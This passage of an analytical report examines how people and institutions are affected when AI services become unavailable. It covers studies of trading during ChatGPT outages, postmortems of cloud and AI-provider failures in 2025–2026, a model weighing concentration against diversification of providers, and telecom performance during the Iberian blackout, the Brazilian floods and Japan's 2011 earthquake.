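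The evidence from share trading is clearer. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that American trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, a Singapore Management University article, puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, while another article from the university puts it at about 6%. The decline appeared only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with fresh news. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages.

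The fall in trading shows that many people stopped trading, or traded less, when they could have carried on with a search engine. That isn't necessarily a loss, since an investor who waits two hours may be no worse off.

The newest evidence covers a period when people had many more AI tools to choose from. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a registry of AI outages with records from the Ethereum blockchain, where automated programs trade for small profits, for example by exploiting price differences between exchanges. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of normal. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123% of normal. The rebound could be due to chance, and total releases over the four days were about 15% below normal. The same operators' releases of other new programs showed no clear fall, so a general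 slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

Trading programs that were already running kept working during outages, making price-difference trades at 99% of their usual rate. They ran without the AI because a trade takes milliseconds and a cloud model takes seconds to reply. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall during outages, for reasons Wu leaves unresolved. Work that an AI has already finished can therefore remain usable when the AI is unavailable. In a disaster, a family that had used a chatbot to write an evacuation plan would still have the plan if they had printed it.

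Oh and colleagues had ten people give up AI for four working days and collected 200 diary entries from them. The participants went back to web searches, which now felt laborious, accepted lower standards in their writing, and sometimes worked overtime. Several had become reluctant to ask other people for help. One feared looking like a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for a person who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. But some of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

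The participants also put tasks off until the study ended, which they could do because they knew the end date. Someone deciding whether to leave a house as the water rises can't wait four days, so the study probably understates the harm of losing AI for urgent questions. It may overstate the harm in other ways, because some participants felt at a disadvantage to colleagues who still had AI, whereas a general outage would slow everyone down.

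### AI use in disasters

All these experiments took place while power and phone networks were working. There is very little evidence from actual disasters. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025), a systematic review, draws partly on research into medical and military decisions. Its sources on disasters include designs for an aerial survey system and an information bot. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025), on emergency communication in the Nordic countries, describes how AI can help emergency centres pick out important information from a large volume of messages and turn complex risk data into maps.

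How useful an AI tool is to responders doesn't show how badly an agency would cope without it. An emergency centre that uses AI to sort messages depends on it heavily if nobody on the shift can sort them by hand, but only slightly if staff practise doing so every month.

The most direct evidence of how the general public uses chatbots in a disaster would be surveys of survivors or a provider's logs from the affected area. Little of either has been published, even for 2025 and 2026, so nobody can say with confidence what share of people turn to a chatbot in a flood or a blackout. People might open the app they use every day out of habit, or they might prefer the radio and official alerts. Logs, like outage reports, also leave out everyone without a connection, so low traffic from a flooded town could mean that people did not need the service or that they could not reach it.

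### The Kakao failure of October 2022

The South Korean messaging app KakaoTalk, which is not an AI service, has had a large outage. It had more than 47 million users in the country, or 92% of the population, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Its operator, Kakao, also runs apps for maps, payments, taxis and music.

At 3:33 pm on Saturday 15 October 2022, a fire started among batteries in the electrical room of a data centre south of Seoul. Asia Economy's *Daily Life Paralyzed by a Single Fire... Some Services Unpredictable for Recovery* reports that the fire cut power to the servers, which stopped most of Kakao's services at once, and that it took about eight hours to put out. Some services came back after about ten hours, but Kakao needed four days to return to normal, according to The Straits Times' *Massive Kakao outage prompts S. Korea to ponder over-reliance* (2022).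 The newspaper describes Monica Kim, 34, who received none of her usual messages, could not buy a friend's birthday present, and could not call a taxi, so she took public transport instead.

The fire was a common cause in the strict sense, and it also disabled some of the substitutes. If different companies run the messaging app and the payment app, a person whose payment fails can message a friend to borrow money, but Kakao's customers lost both services. Phone calls, ordinary text messages, cash and buses did not depend on Kakao's servers, so they still worked. The loss for Kim's journey was fairly small, because the bus or train was a tolerable replacement for the taxi. A taxi driver who got most of his passengers through the app probably lost much more.

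The same fire also hit Naver, South Korea's other big internet company, but spare capacity let Naver recover days sooner than Kakao. TechSpot's *Datacenter fire temporarily cripples South Korean web giants, sparking monopoly concerns* (2022) reports that Naver restored its services from a backup within hours. Kakao's own inquiry blamed the length of its outage partly on a lack of data-centre redundancy and partly on the absence of a team to direct the response, according to Lee (2022).

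The political reaction was strong for an outage that seems mostly to have caused inconvenience. President Yoon Suk-yeol called Kakao "no different from the national communication network" and ordered an investigation. Whon Namkoong, one of Kakao's two chief executives, resigned, and Kang (2022) describes a debate about whether one company should hold so much of the economy. The concern was reasonable, because the same outage could do more harm in a disaster. The fire happened on an ordinary weekend, with power and phone service working across the rest of the country. During an earthquake, people would have needed the messages more, and the phone network they used instead might have been damaged or overloaded.

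### Back to where people were before

Losing AI may only take people back to 2021, when nobody had ChatGPT and people still got through floods and blackouts. Decent evidence supports this view. The Norwegian doctors ended up about where they had started, Kim got home without a taxi app, and the diary participants found colleagues to ask. People also improvise well in disasters, and neighbours commonly share food, phones and information long before official help arrives.

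The comparison with the past must also assume the same conditions in both periods. A blackout in 2021 would have cut people off from web search and online maps too, so most of what they lose in a blackout today is not due to AI. Only the second bracket, the erosion of older means, counts as harm added by reliance on AI.

But the view holds only while the older means survive, because people improvise with what they have. Italian programmers still had Copilot and their own training, and Koreans still had buses and cash. The 80 agents in the call centre can't make up for the 20 colleagues who have left, and a neighbour who threw out her paper map years ago can't lend it. Each year of reliable service gives people and institutions another reason to keep fewer of these alternatives.

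The erosion is also hard to see in advance. While the service works, people observe only V, and a call centre with 80 agents answers as many calls as it did with 100. An operator could measure O(now) by switching the AI off for an hour on a quiet afternoon and counting the unanswered calls.

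## Failures at the provider: cloud regions and shared suppliers

The fire that stopped Kakao shut down a single data centre. In the biggest cloud failures of 2025, the buildings had power and most of the servers worked, but faulty software kept customers from using them. A software fault can spread much further than a fire, sometimes to every continent within seconds.

### How a fault in one place spreads

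Many of these failures start in the control plane, the part of a cloud system that manages resources rather than doing users' work. It starts new servers, checks that customers are within their limits and decides where traffic goes. BTW Media explains that applications can often carry on with existing work when the control plane is briefly down, but they get into trouble when they need a new server, a different route or a move to a backup site, because the control plane has to arrange these. A service whose demand jumps in a disaster may need all three.

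Name lookup is another weak point. If a DNS record disappears, healthy servers become unreachable because other computers can no longer look up their addresses. Login is also vulnerable when customers in many regions sign in through servers in a single region, because an outage there can lock them all out.

A faulty setting can reach every cloud region almost at once. Cloud companies usually install new software in one region at a time so they can catch a bug before it reaches the others. But some settings, such as a customer's usage limits, have to match worldwide, so the company copies them to every region almost immediately.

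Several of these functions may also run on the same equipment. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a large failure in its Northern Virginia region on 7 December 2021. According to the company's account (AWS, 2021), an internal network carried name lookup, authorisation, parts of the control plane for servers, and the monitoring that engineers need to find a fault.

### The AWS failure of 20 October 2025

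The same region failed again at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to track their own work.

DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS uses software to keep its DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run in separate parts of the region so that one can fail without stopping the others. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

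1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor ran its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force.
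5. The deletion removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

AWS ran several Enactors to protect itself against the loss of one, and the fault could only arise because there was more than one.

Engineers found the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 am. DynamoDB was working normally by 2:40 am, but the wider failure lasted until 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

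Most of the extra time was spent recovering EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers. Its management software checks in with each physical server every few minutes, and those checks relied on DynamoDB. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 would not start new ones on a physical server that had missed its checks. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to re-register so many physical servers that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS describes this as a congestive collapse, and it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 am every physical server had registered again.

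New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network connections until 10:36 am. Health checks began to fail on machines waiting for a connection, and sometimes on healthy machines behind them. An automatic safeguard responded by taking capacity out of service, including some that was working, until engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 am.

The failure also affected other regions. Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems there. In every region, some users of Redshift, a service for analysing data, could not run queries for about an hour and a half because a defect made Redshift rely on the login system in Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and blocked legitimate customers.

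Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, failed too. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and the service did not fully recover until 1:20 pm. A clinic that ran its chatbot on AWS and its phone line on Connect could have lost both, much as Kakao's customers lost messaging and payments together.

It is harder to establish how much the failure disrupted AI services. AWS's account doesn't name any. Ookla cites the event as an example of a control-plane failure that spread to AI platforms. It counted more than 315,000 problem reports from American users, according to IEEE ComSoc, but these concern AWS as a whole, so they don't show how many people lost access to a chatbot. An AI service with enough servers already running might have had few problems at first. Its problems would have grown through the American morning, as demand rose and it could not add servers.

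### When every region fails at once

Customers who had copied their DynamoDB data to another region could still use the copy during the AWS failure. InfoQ (2025) describes a debate that followed among engineers about spreading systems over several regions or leaving the public cloud. Using several regions would have given little protection against the Google Cloud failure of 12 June 2025.

Google had added a new check on customers' usage limits on 29 May. It installed the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. According to Google's report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), such a change arrived at about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. In each region, the program that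 checks requests read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google could have contained the fault with a feature flag, which turns on new code for a few regions at a time. It had instead built a control that turned the new check off, called a "red-button" in the copy of the report on Ventrata's status page. The button could shorten a failure but not prevent it from starting in every region.

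Most regions recovered within two hours, but one in the central United States took longer because its database was overloaded. Google Cloud's *RESOLVED* (2025) gives the outage's total length as three hours, while BTW Media gives more than seven, probably because some products recovered much later than others. More than 50 cloud services had problems, including Vertex AI, which businesses use to build on Google's AI models. As in the AWS failure, servers that customers were already running were not directly affected, according to BTW Media.

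Microsoft had a comparable failure on 29 October 2025, nine days after the AWS outage. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* attributes it to a configuration error in the network that delivers content to users. The failure disrupted services in several regions for eight hours and affected customers as different as Alaska Airlines and the bank NatWest.

Physical damage, such as AWS sites in the Gulf suffered in March 2026, does not spread to data centres on other continents, so a service with spare servers there can keep running, though its answers may arrive a little later. But repairing a building takes more than correcting a record, and the site may be out of action for far longer than the half-day that the Virginia failure lasted. Whatever damaged the data centre may also endanger people nearby, who would then lose any AI service that ran only there just when they had urgent questions.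 By contrast, a software fault in Virginia is no more likely to happen during a disaster in Spain than at any other time.

### Faults inside the AI company

AI companies also run control planes, the software that coordinates their servers. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how OpenAI's failed in December 2024. OpenAI installed a system for collecting measurements from its servers, and every server began sending resource-intensive requests to the control plane. The requests overwhelmed it in most of OpenAI's large clusters, and nearly all the company's products were down for four hours.

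On 10 June 2025, a routine update to host machines reduced OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI reports that about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak and that full recovery took until mid-afternoon. According to OpenAI, a configuration update in July 2026 broke login for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much web traffic to too few servers, and OpenAI took about 40 minutes to reverse the change.

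OpenAI's own changes started each of these four outages, but its suppliers have caused others. Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database that ChatGPT relied on, once failed at about 3:30 am. Microsoft had repaired it by 4:25 am, but ChatGPT's web servers then began failing their health checks, and the problems lasted until 7:08 am. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* records that engineers suspected repeated retries by users, which can prolong a short fault. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" to end another outage. The notice did not name the provider, BTW Media reported. Customers therefore could not tell whether another AI company depended on it.

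### Counting days of disruption

Ookla's count of days with heavy disruption rose from six to 51 in a year, but it is based on user reports, so it also rises as more people use a service. It is especially sensitive to growth because it compares each day with the service's own median. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes, and by March 2026 it averaged 2,830 a day. If Ookla took the median over all 471 days it studied, the long quiet period would lower it. With a median of 283 or lower, an average day in March 2026 would have counted as a heavy-disruption day. Claude accounted for most of the 51 days and the other three services together for 12, so much of the increase could come from this effect. For ChatGPT, which was already large, the number of reports on a typical day is a better guide, and it fell compared with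 the year before.

The 51 is also a total across the four services, so it does not show how often two of them failed on the same day, which is what someone who keeps a second chatbot as a backup needs to know.

### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. The times below are Pacific and come from company statements and status pages, as reported by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

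| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, with no cause given |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 am | 9:15 or 9:55 am | A "routing error" |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. This probably overstates how long people could use none of the three, because OpenAI applied a fix at 8:17 am and only later recorded a second period of errors. Each service also kept working for some users.

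People soon suspected a shared cloud company. 9to5Google pointed to Microsoft's Azure, which all three companies use and which was also getting a burst of problem reports. But Azure, AWS and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, a gateway company that many AI services rely on, told ITPro that its services were "operating normally".

The burst of reports is weak evidence that Microsoft was at fault, since people who can't reach a chatbot may blame the wrong company. Gemini drew around 500 reports the same morning, according to Notebookcheck, although Google announced no outage.

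Memphis is a more plausible link, at least for two of the services. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed in the spring to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. A failure in Memphis could therefore have stopped two rival chatbots at once. Anthropic has not said whether its problems began there, and it also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure.

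The rental deal also complicates this theory. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX leased out the site because it could not make it work for its own models, partly because of delays in the links to two other campuses more than ten miles away. If Anthropic had the whole building, Grok presumably ran mostly elsewhere. A fault that hit both companies' services would then have to be in something the sites shared, such as a power supply or network link, unless SpaceXAI had kept some of Grok's systems at Colossus 1.

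### Could it have been chance?

IsDown, which tracks status pages, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI in January 2026. Anthropic's rate was about one every 31 hours, so an unrelated incident there had less than a 1% chance of starting within seven minutes of Grok's. At OpenAI's rate, an unrelated incident had about a 5% chance of starting while Grok and Claude were both down.

These figures are rough. Most of the January incidents were minor, the rates may have changed by September, and incidents probably cluster in American working hours, which makes coincidences more likely. Anyone who watches status pages for years will also see some unlikely overlaps. Still, the timing makes a shared cause fairly credible for Claude and Grok, while a separate fault at OpenAI would not be very surprising. OpenAI's routing change in July had already shown that ChatGPT could fail this way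 without a fault at another company.

Some users proposed a cascade in which people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI did not mention overload in its explanation, and the rush alone was probably not enough to overload ChatGPT. Based on Momentic's web-visit figures, ChatGPT's traffic would have risen by only about a fifth if every Claude visit had gone there instead.

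A rush from ChatGPT to its smaller rivals would be much harder to absorb than one in the other direction. If a tenth of ChatGPT's visits moved to Claude, Claude's traffic would rise by almost half. If all of them moved to Gemini, Gemini's traffic would more than triple. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that rivals got busier during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026 but gives no figures. Visits are an imperfect measure of load, because one long coding task can use far more computing power than a simple question.

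### Suppliers that rivals share

A clearer case of rivals failing together came on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare had an outage of about five and a half hours. The outage took ChatGPT offline, and Claude reportedly had trouble too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare told Axios (2025) that it had no evidence of an attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models and servers could have been working normally, because requests were failing at Cloudflare's gateway before reaching them.

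During that outage, Windows Central's *ChatGPT was completely down* recommended Microsoft Copilot, which used mostly the same models as ChatGPT but whose traffic did not pass through Cloudflare. Yet Windows Report's *[UPDATE] Global Cloudflare Outage Fixed; ChatGPT, Gemini, X & More Back Online* reported that both Copilot and Gemini failed in its tests. Copilot may have worked only in some places or at some times, and it may have struggled with extra visitors or with a supplier that used Cloudflare. A user who follows such advice in an emergency can't know in advance whether the recommended service will work.

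A company can depend on a cloud provider indirectly, through its suppliers. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the Google Cloud failure of June 2025 affected some Cloudflare services. A company that had avoided Google could therefore still have lost a service that day through Cloudflare. Its contracts would show that it relied on Cloudflare but not that Cloudflare relied on Google, and it might not learn this until both failed.

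Buying access to several models through one product doesn't always prevent an outage. Cursor, a coding tool that can use models from different companies, confirmed an outage on 3 September caused by Claude and Grok being down.

### What a second provider is worth

Even so, a second provider helps with many ordinary failures. Five of the eight OpenAI outages came from OpenAI's own systems. Four were changes that went wrong between December 2024 and July 2026, and the fifth was the routing error of 3 September. An unrelated provider should normally have kept working during these. The other three came from Cosmos DB, Cloudflare and the unnamed supplier, and a backup would have helped only if it didn't depend on the same supplier. The eight outages were chosen because their causes are public, so they can't give a reliable proportion, but they show that shared suppliers are far from the only cause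 of failure.

A person who uses a chatbot on her phone may be able to switch to another in a minute if she already has an account with it. If she doesn't, she might struggle to create one during a rush of new users. The second chatbot also won't have her earlier conversations, so if she had spent an hour describing a relative's medicines, she would have to start again.

Organisations have more to prepare. Ticong explains that software tied to one company's model switches to a backup automatically only if engineers have built that in, and that staff may lack access to the backup or need to rewrite their instructions for it. She suggests removing the main model from a task for a while and checking whether employees can finish it with the backup. An emergency centre could run this test on a quiet morning to find problems such as a missing password before a disaster.

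Advice to switch can also be too vague to use. During one multi-service outage, University of Iowa ITS listed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as having problems and told people to "use alternative tools for critical tasks if needed", without naming any.

Buyers can't choose an independent backup unless they know what each provider depends on. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers, and to keeping it available for at least five years. Its account of the October failure is detailed enough for customers to see which services relied on DynamoDB and which login systems relied on its Virginia region. SpaceXAI's apology for the Memphis failure gave its partners' customers no comparable detail.

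### The case for concentration

Splitting users among many providers also has a drawback, because a small provider may fail more often than a large one. A large company can pay engineers to watch its systems through the night, keep spare servers in several regions and test repairs before it needs them. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find an unusual fault that began shortly before midnight, while a firm with five engineers might have taken until morning.

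Using several suppliers also requires a system to choose between them, and that system can fail. On 20 October, AWS's automatic health checks took working capacity out of service, and its support centre moved successfully to another region but then locked customers out. If a hospital connects to three AI models through a switch it built itself, a fault in the switch can cut off all three.

Whether concentration is worthwhile depends on how much less often the large provider fails and how quickly harm grows with the size of an outage. Suppose an outage affecting n people does harm in proportion to n^a. If a is 1, doubling the number of people affected doubles the harm. If a is 2, it quadruples the harm, as might happen when people compete for scarce help.

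With one large provider and N users, the average harm per day is proportional to p(large) × N^a, where p(large) is the chance that the provider fails that day. With k small providers of equal size that fail independently, it is about k × p(small) × (N/k)^a, as long as failures are rare enough that overlaps don't matter. The large provider does less harm on average if:

p(large) / p(small) < k^(1 − a)

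| How harm grows | Against 10 small providers, the large one must fail | Against 100 small providers, the large one must fail |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number affected (a = 1) | Less often than each small one | Less often than each small one |
| Somewhat faster (a = 1.5) | Less than about a third as often | Less than a tenth as often |
| With the square of the number affected (a = 2) | Less than a tenth as often | Less than a hundredth as often |

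For everyday work, where a is close to 1, any real advantage in reliability is enough to make the large provider the better choice. For urgent questions in a disaster, that advantage must be much larger, and it must hold during disasters as well as over an ordinary year.

Hidden shared suppliers strengthen the case for concentration, because small providers that rent from the same cloud company are less independent than they look. Suppose that 30% of each small provider's failures come from a supplier that all ten share, a β of 0.3 in the beta-factor model. When a is 2, the large provider then has to fail less than 37% as often as each small one for concentration to be the better choice, instead of less than 10%. Small providers that share a cloud can be less reliable than a large one and still have many of their failures at the same time.

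The available data do not show whether large AI providers fail less often. IsDown recorded no incidents in January for Gemini, DeepSeek, Perplexity and several others, but companies differ in how readily they announce faults, and IsDown warns against comparing providers of such different sizes. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT is available 99.64% of the time, which means about 31 hours of downtime a year. Large companies can also be poorly prepared, as Kakao's four-day recovery showed.

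Most people can reasonably rely on one large, well-run chatbot and keep a second account for outages. A hospital or emergency centre needs a backup that doesn't share the main provider's cloud region, gateway or login supplier, with a contract that reserves capacity. Without reserved capacity, its staff would be competing for service with millions of people who had just lost ChatGPT.

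## Failures of access: blackouts and disaster communications

A hospital with two independent AI providers still needs a working connection to reach either. At 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and over the next ten hours millions of people lost their phone signal. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the rest of Europe's grid was undisturbed, apart from a small area of southern France that lost power very briefly. An AI company's data centre in Ireland or Germany could therefore have answered questions from Seville or Lisbon, but many people had no way to send them.

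### How the grid collapsed

A panel from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found that the voltage had risen too high. Power stations disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. But many of them also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the stations that remained.

The panel found no single root cause. Grid operators had just damped a series of oscillations with measures that also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants in Spain were not set up to respond to changes in voltage, some conventional power stations did less to control it than the rules required, and staff had to manually switch some of the equipment that lowers it. The first large loss, of 355 megawatts around Granada, came at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

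The blackout was a cascade within the grid, but for phone users it was a common cause of failure, because it cut mains power to cell sites, home routers and chargers across Portugal and Spain at the same moment. The grid was back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*.

### Cell sites on batteries

Most phones did not lose their signal immediately. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) uses background phone scans collected by Ookla to estimate the share of people who could find no network. On a normal day in Spain, that share is below 0.5%.

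The share of users without signal rose sharply within half an hour, as small city sites with no room for batteries lost power. After two hours, about 12% of the worst-hit operator's users had no signal. The losses then slowed for several hours. Kehoe infers that operators fit batteries in tiers, such as two, four or six hours, so cell sites fail in batches. The large masts that cover wide areas mostly lasted longest, and many people lost signal when they failed four to eight hours into the blackout. At the worst point, between 9 and 10 pm, more than half of users in many regions had no signal.

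Service returned as the power came back. In parts of Andalusia, more than half of users still had no signal at six the next morning.

People were therefore much more likely to be able to send a question at lunchtime than at nine in the evening. Yet some needs grow as an outage goes on, because fridges warm up and it gets dark. Phone batteries also run down. A phone with a flat battery can't report its lack of signal, so the true share of people cut off was probably higher than Kehoe's figures.

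Having a signal did not guarantee a usable connection either. The blackout cut off home Wi-Fi, so people switched to mobile data while operators were trying to save power. Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025) shows that traffic on one Portuguese mobile network more than doubled after the power failed, then fell over several hours to about half the previous week's level. Median download speed in Portugal fell from about 40 megabits per second to as little as 15.

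### Four operators in Portugal

The same blackout affected Portugal's mobile companies very differently. The table shows the worst point for each company, as reported in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025). The last column applies these figures to the example of the woman with the chatbot question. It keeps the invented chances that her phone is charged (90%), the backhaul works (95%) and the provider works (99.9%), but replaces the invented figure for cell sites with each company's real one.

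| Operator | Highest share without signal | Her chance of an answer at that point |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% | About 72% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | About 60% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | About 26% |
| Digi | Over 90% | Below 9% |

Six to eight hours into the blackout, MEO's customers were on average half as likely to have lost service as NOS's, a quarter as likely as Vodafone's and a sixth as likely as Digi's. Kehoe attributes MEO's result to large batteries at many of its sites. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* puts the battery life of Portuguese base stations at two to eight hours and says the most critical ones have generators.

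Digi's network was new and mostly urban, with many sites on rooftops that have little space for batteries. More than 90% of its customers lost their signal within four hours, and service was still badly disrupted a day later, long after power had returned. Kehoe suspects that equipment in the core of Digi's network, in Lisbon, also failed, in which case bigger rooftop batteries would not have been enough.

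Customers could hardly have predicted which company would do best. Vodafone was the second worst of the four companies in Portugal, but in Spain its customers were less than half as likely to lose service as Orange's.

A second SIM card from another operator offers some protection, much like a second chatbot account. If 16% of MEO's customers and 30% of NOS's had lost their signal independently, someone with both cards would have had about a 5% chance of losing both. The true chance could have been as high as 16%, because both companies' batteries run out first where the power stays off longest. NOS and Vodafone also share equipment at rural and inland sites, so having cards from both would have helped little in those areas.

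MEO's performance shows that operators can greatly reduce the number of people cut off, though not cheaply. Kehoe notes that long-lasting backup power is often uneconomic at a large proportion of sites. Spain has since planned a rule on backup power, which would partly take that decision away from operators.

### The core network kept running

The core of the internet did much better than its edges. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes measurements at four of the largest internet exchange points in Spain and Portugal. Traffic fell by between 33% and 70% within minutes, then settled at about its usual night-time level. It never stopped, because the exchanges and most data centres had batteries and generators. Much of the missing traffic would have come from homes and offices with no power, so the core had spare capacity while the surviving cell sites were congested.

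Hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at one large data centre began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. According to Hohlfeld, this disrupted routing between the world's networks more than the blackout itself had.

Backup fuel also runs out. Shreedhar and colleagues note that the industry standard requires a data centre to store enough to run for 12 hours. A Spanish site that had only that much and received no delivery would have shut down four hours before the grid returned. When an exchange fails, most of its traffic moves to nearby exchanges, which often depend on the same grid.

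Distance protected the AI providers that day, but some companies are moving their models to smaller sites nearer to users, which puts more of the path between users and the models inside the area of a regional blackout. A local site needs its own backup power, or the company must be able to send requests to another country when the site fails.

The blackout also cut off internet users in Morocco, which still had electricity, because some Moroccan operators sent most of their international traffic through Spain. Cloudflare saw traffic from one of them, Orange Maroc, fall sharply about 90 minutes after the grid collapsed and later stop altogether. Kehoe reports that operators with extra cables to France or Italy had less trouble. A user in Casablanca could therefore have lost access to a chatbot because of a voltage problem in southern Spain.

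### Floods in southern Brazil

An eight-hour backup battery is little use when the power is off for weeks. In May 2024, floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul affected 2.3 million people, and parts of the capital, Porto Alegre, were under water for more than 30 days. *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (Meyer, Granville and Bertholdo, 2025) uses one operator's records for the city. On 14 May, 76 of the operator's 305 mobile sites were out of service. Water had flooded 24 of them and 21 had no power. Technicians could not reach another 19 to diagnose the fault.

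Most sites in Spain and Portugal needed only electricity to start again, but in Porto Alegre engineers first had to get through the water and replace equipment. Rescue teams added to the damage there by cutting overhead cables so that boats and tall trucks could pass (Bertholdo, Paredes and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications*).

The flood disrupted more of the core than the Iberian blackout had. Of the city's 35 known data centres, 21 went offline. One near the river stayed open because staff brought in generator fuel by boat. The state government had to shut down its own data centre, and its main systems, including those for checking identities and paying social security, were offline for more than 11 days. An AI service running in another country could have stayed online throughout and still been unable to help someone whose claim depended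 on those systems.

Spare links also failed together. The academic network lost all four of its circuits out of the state for 11 hours on 2 May. The circuits appeared separate, but their cables all ran near the same mountain highway, and landslides struck it. In common-cause failure analysis, this shared location is the coupling factor.

Meyer and colleagues argue that older 2G and 3G networks were essential during the flood and warn against Brazil's plans to switch them off. Their failure figures only weakly support this. About 22% of the operator's 2G stations failed, compared with 27% for 3G, 26% for 4G and 25% for 5G. The gap between 2G and the rest is small enough that it could be due to chance.

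The better argument for old networks is their reach. At the shortest ranges the researchers assume, a 2G station covers a radius of 2 km and a 5G station only 0.5 km, so the 2G station serves 16 times the area. If the nearest mast is under water, a phone is more likely to reach the next one on 2G. But the researchers mapped coverage as idealised circles, leaving out hills and buildings. They also note that 5G would reach further on lower frequencies, so the advantage is not specific to 2G.

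Hurricanes can disable a far larger share of a network. The day after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission reported that about 95% of the island's cell sites were out of service. With so few sites left, a person's choice of phone company or chatbot makes almost no difference to whether they can connect.

### Refusing calls on purpose

Networks can also fail without being damaged, when too many people try to use them at once. After the earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011, people across the country tried to ring their families. Japan's communications ministry reported that attempted calls on NTT Docomo, the largest mobile network, rose to about 50 times the normal number.

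Phone companies don't build networks to carry the surge of calls that follows a disaster. A call occupies part of the network for as long as it lasts, so each cell site and exchange can carry only a limited number at once. If a network has room for five times its usual calls and people attempt 50 times as many, nine in ten must fail. Operators therefore refuse most calls as soon as people place them, which stops the exchanges from using capacity on calls they can't complete and keeps room for the emergency services.

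According to the ministry, Japan's mobile companies refused between 70% and 95% of voice calls at the peak. If a network refuses 90% of calls, a caller needs ten attempts on average to get through, and the redialling adds to the load. Restrictions on mobile data were much lighter. Docomo held back up to 30%, and its two main rivals held back none. Emails and messages often arrived late, but the network could queue them until it had capacity, which it can't do with a phone call.

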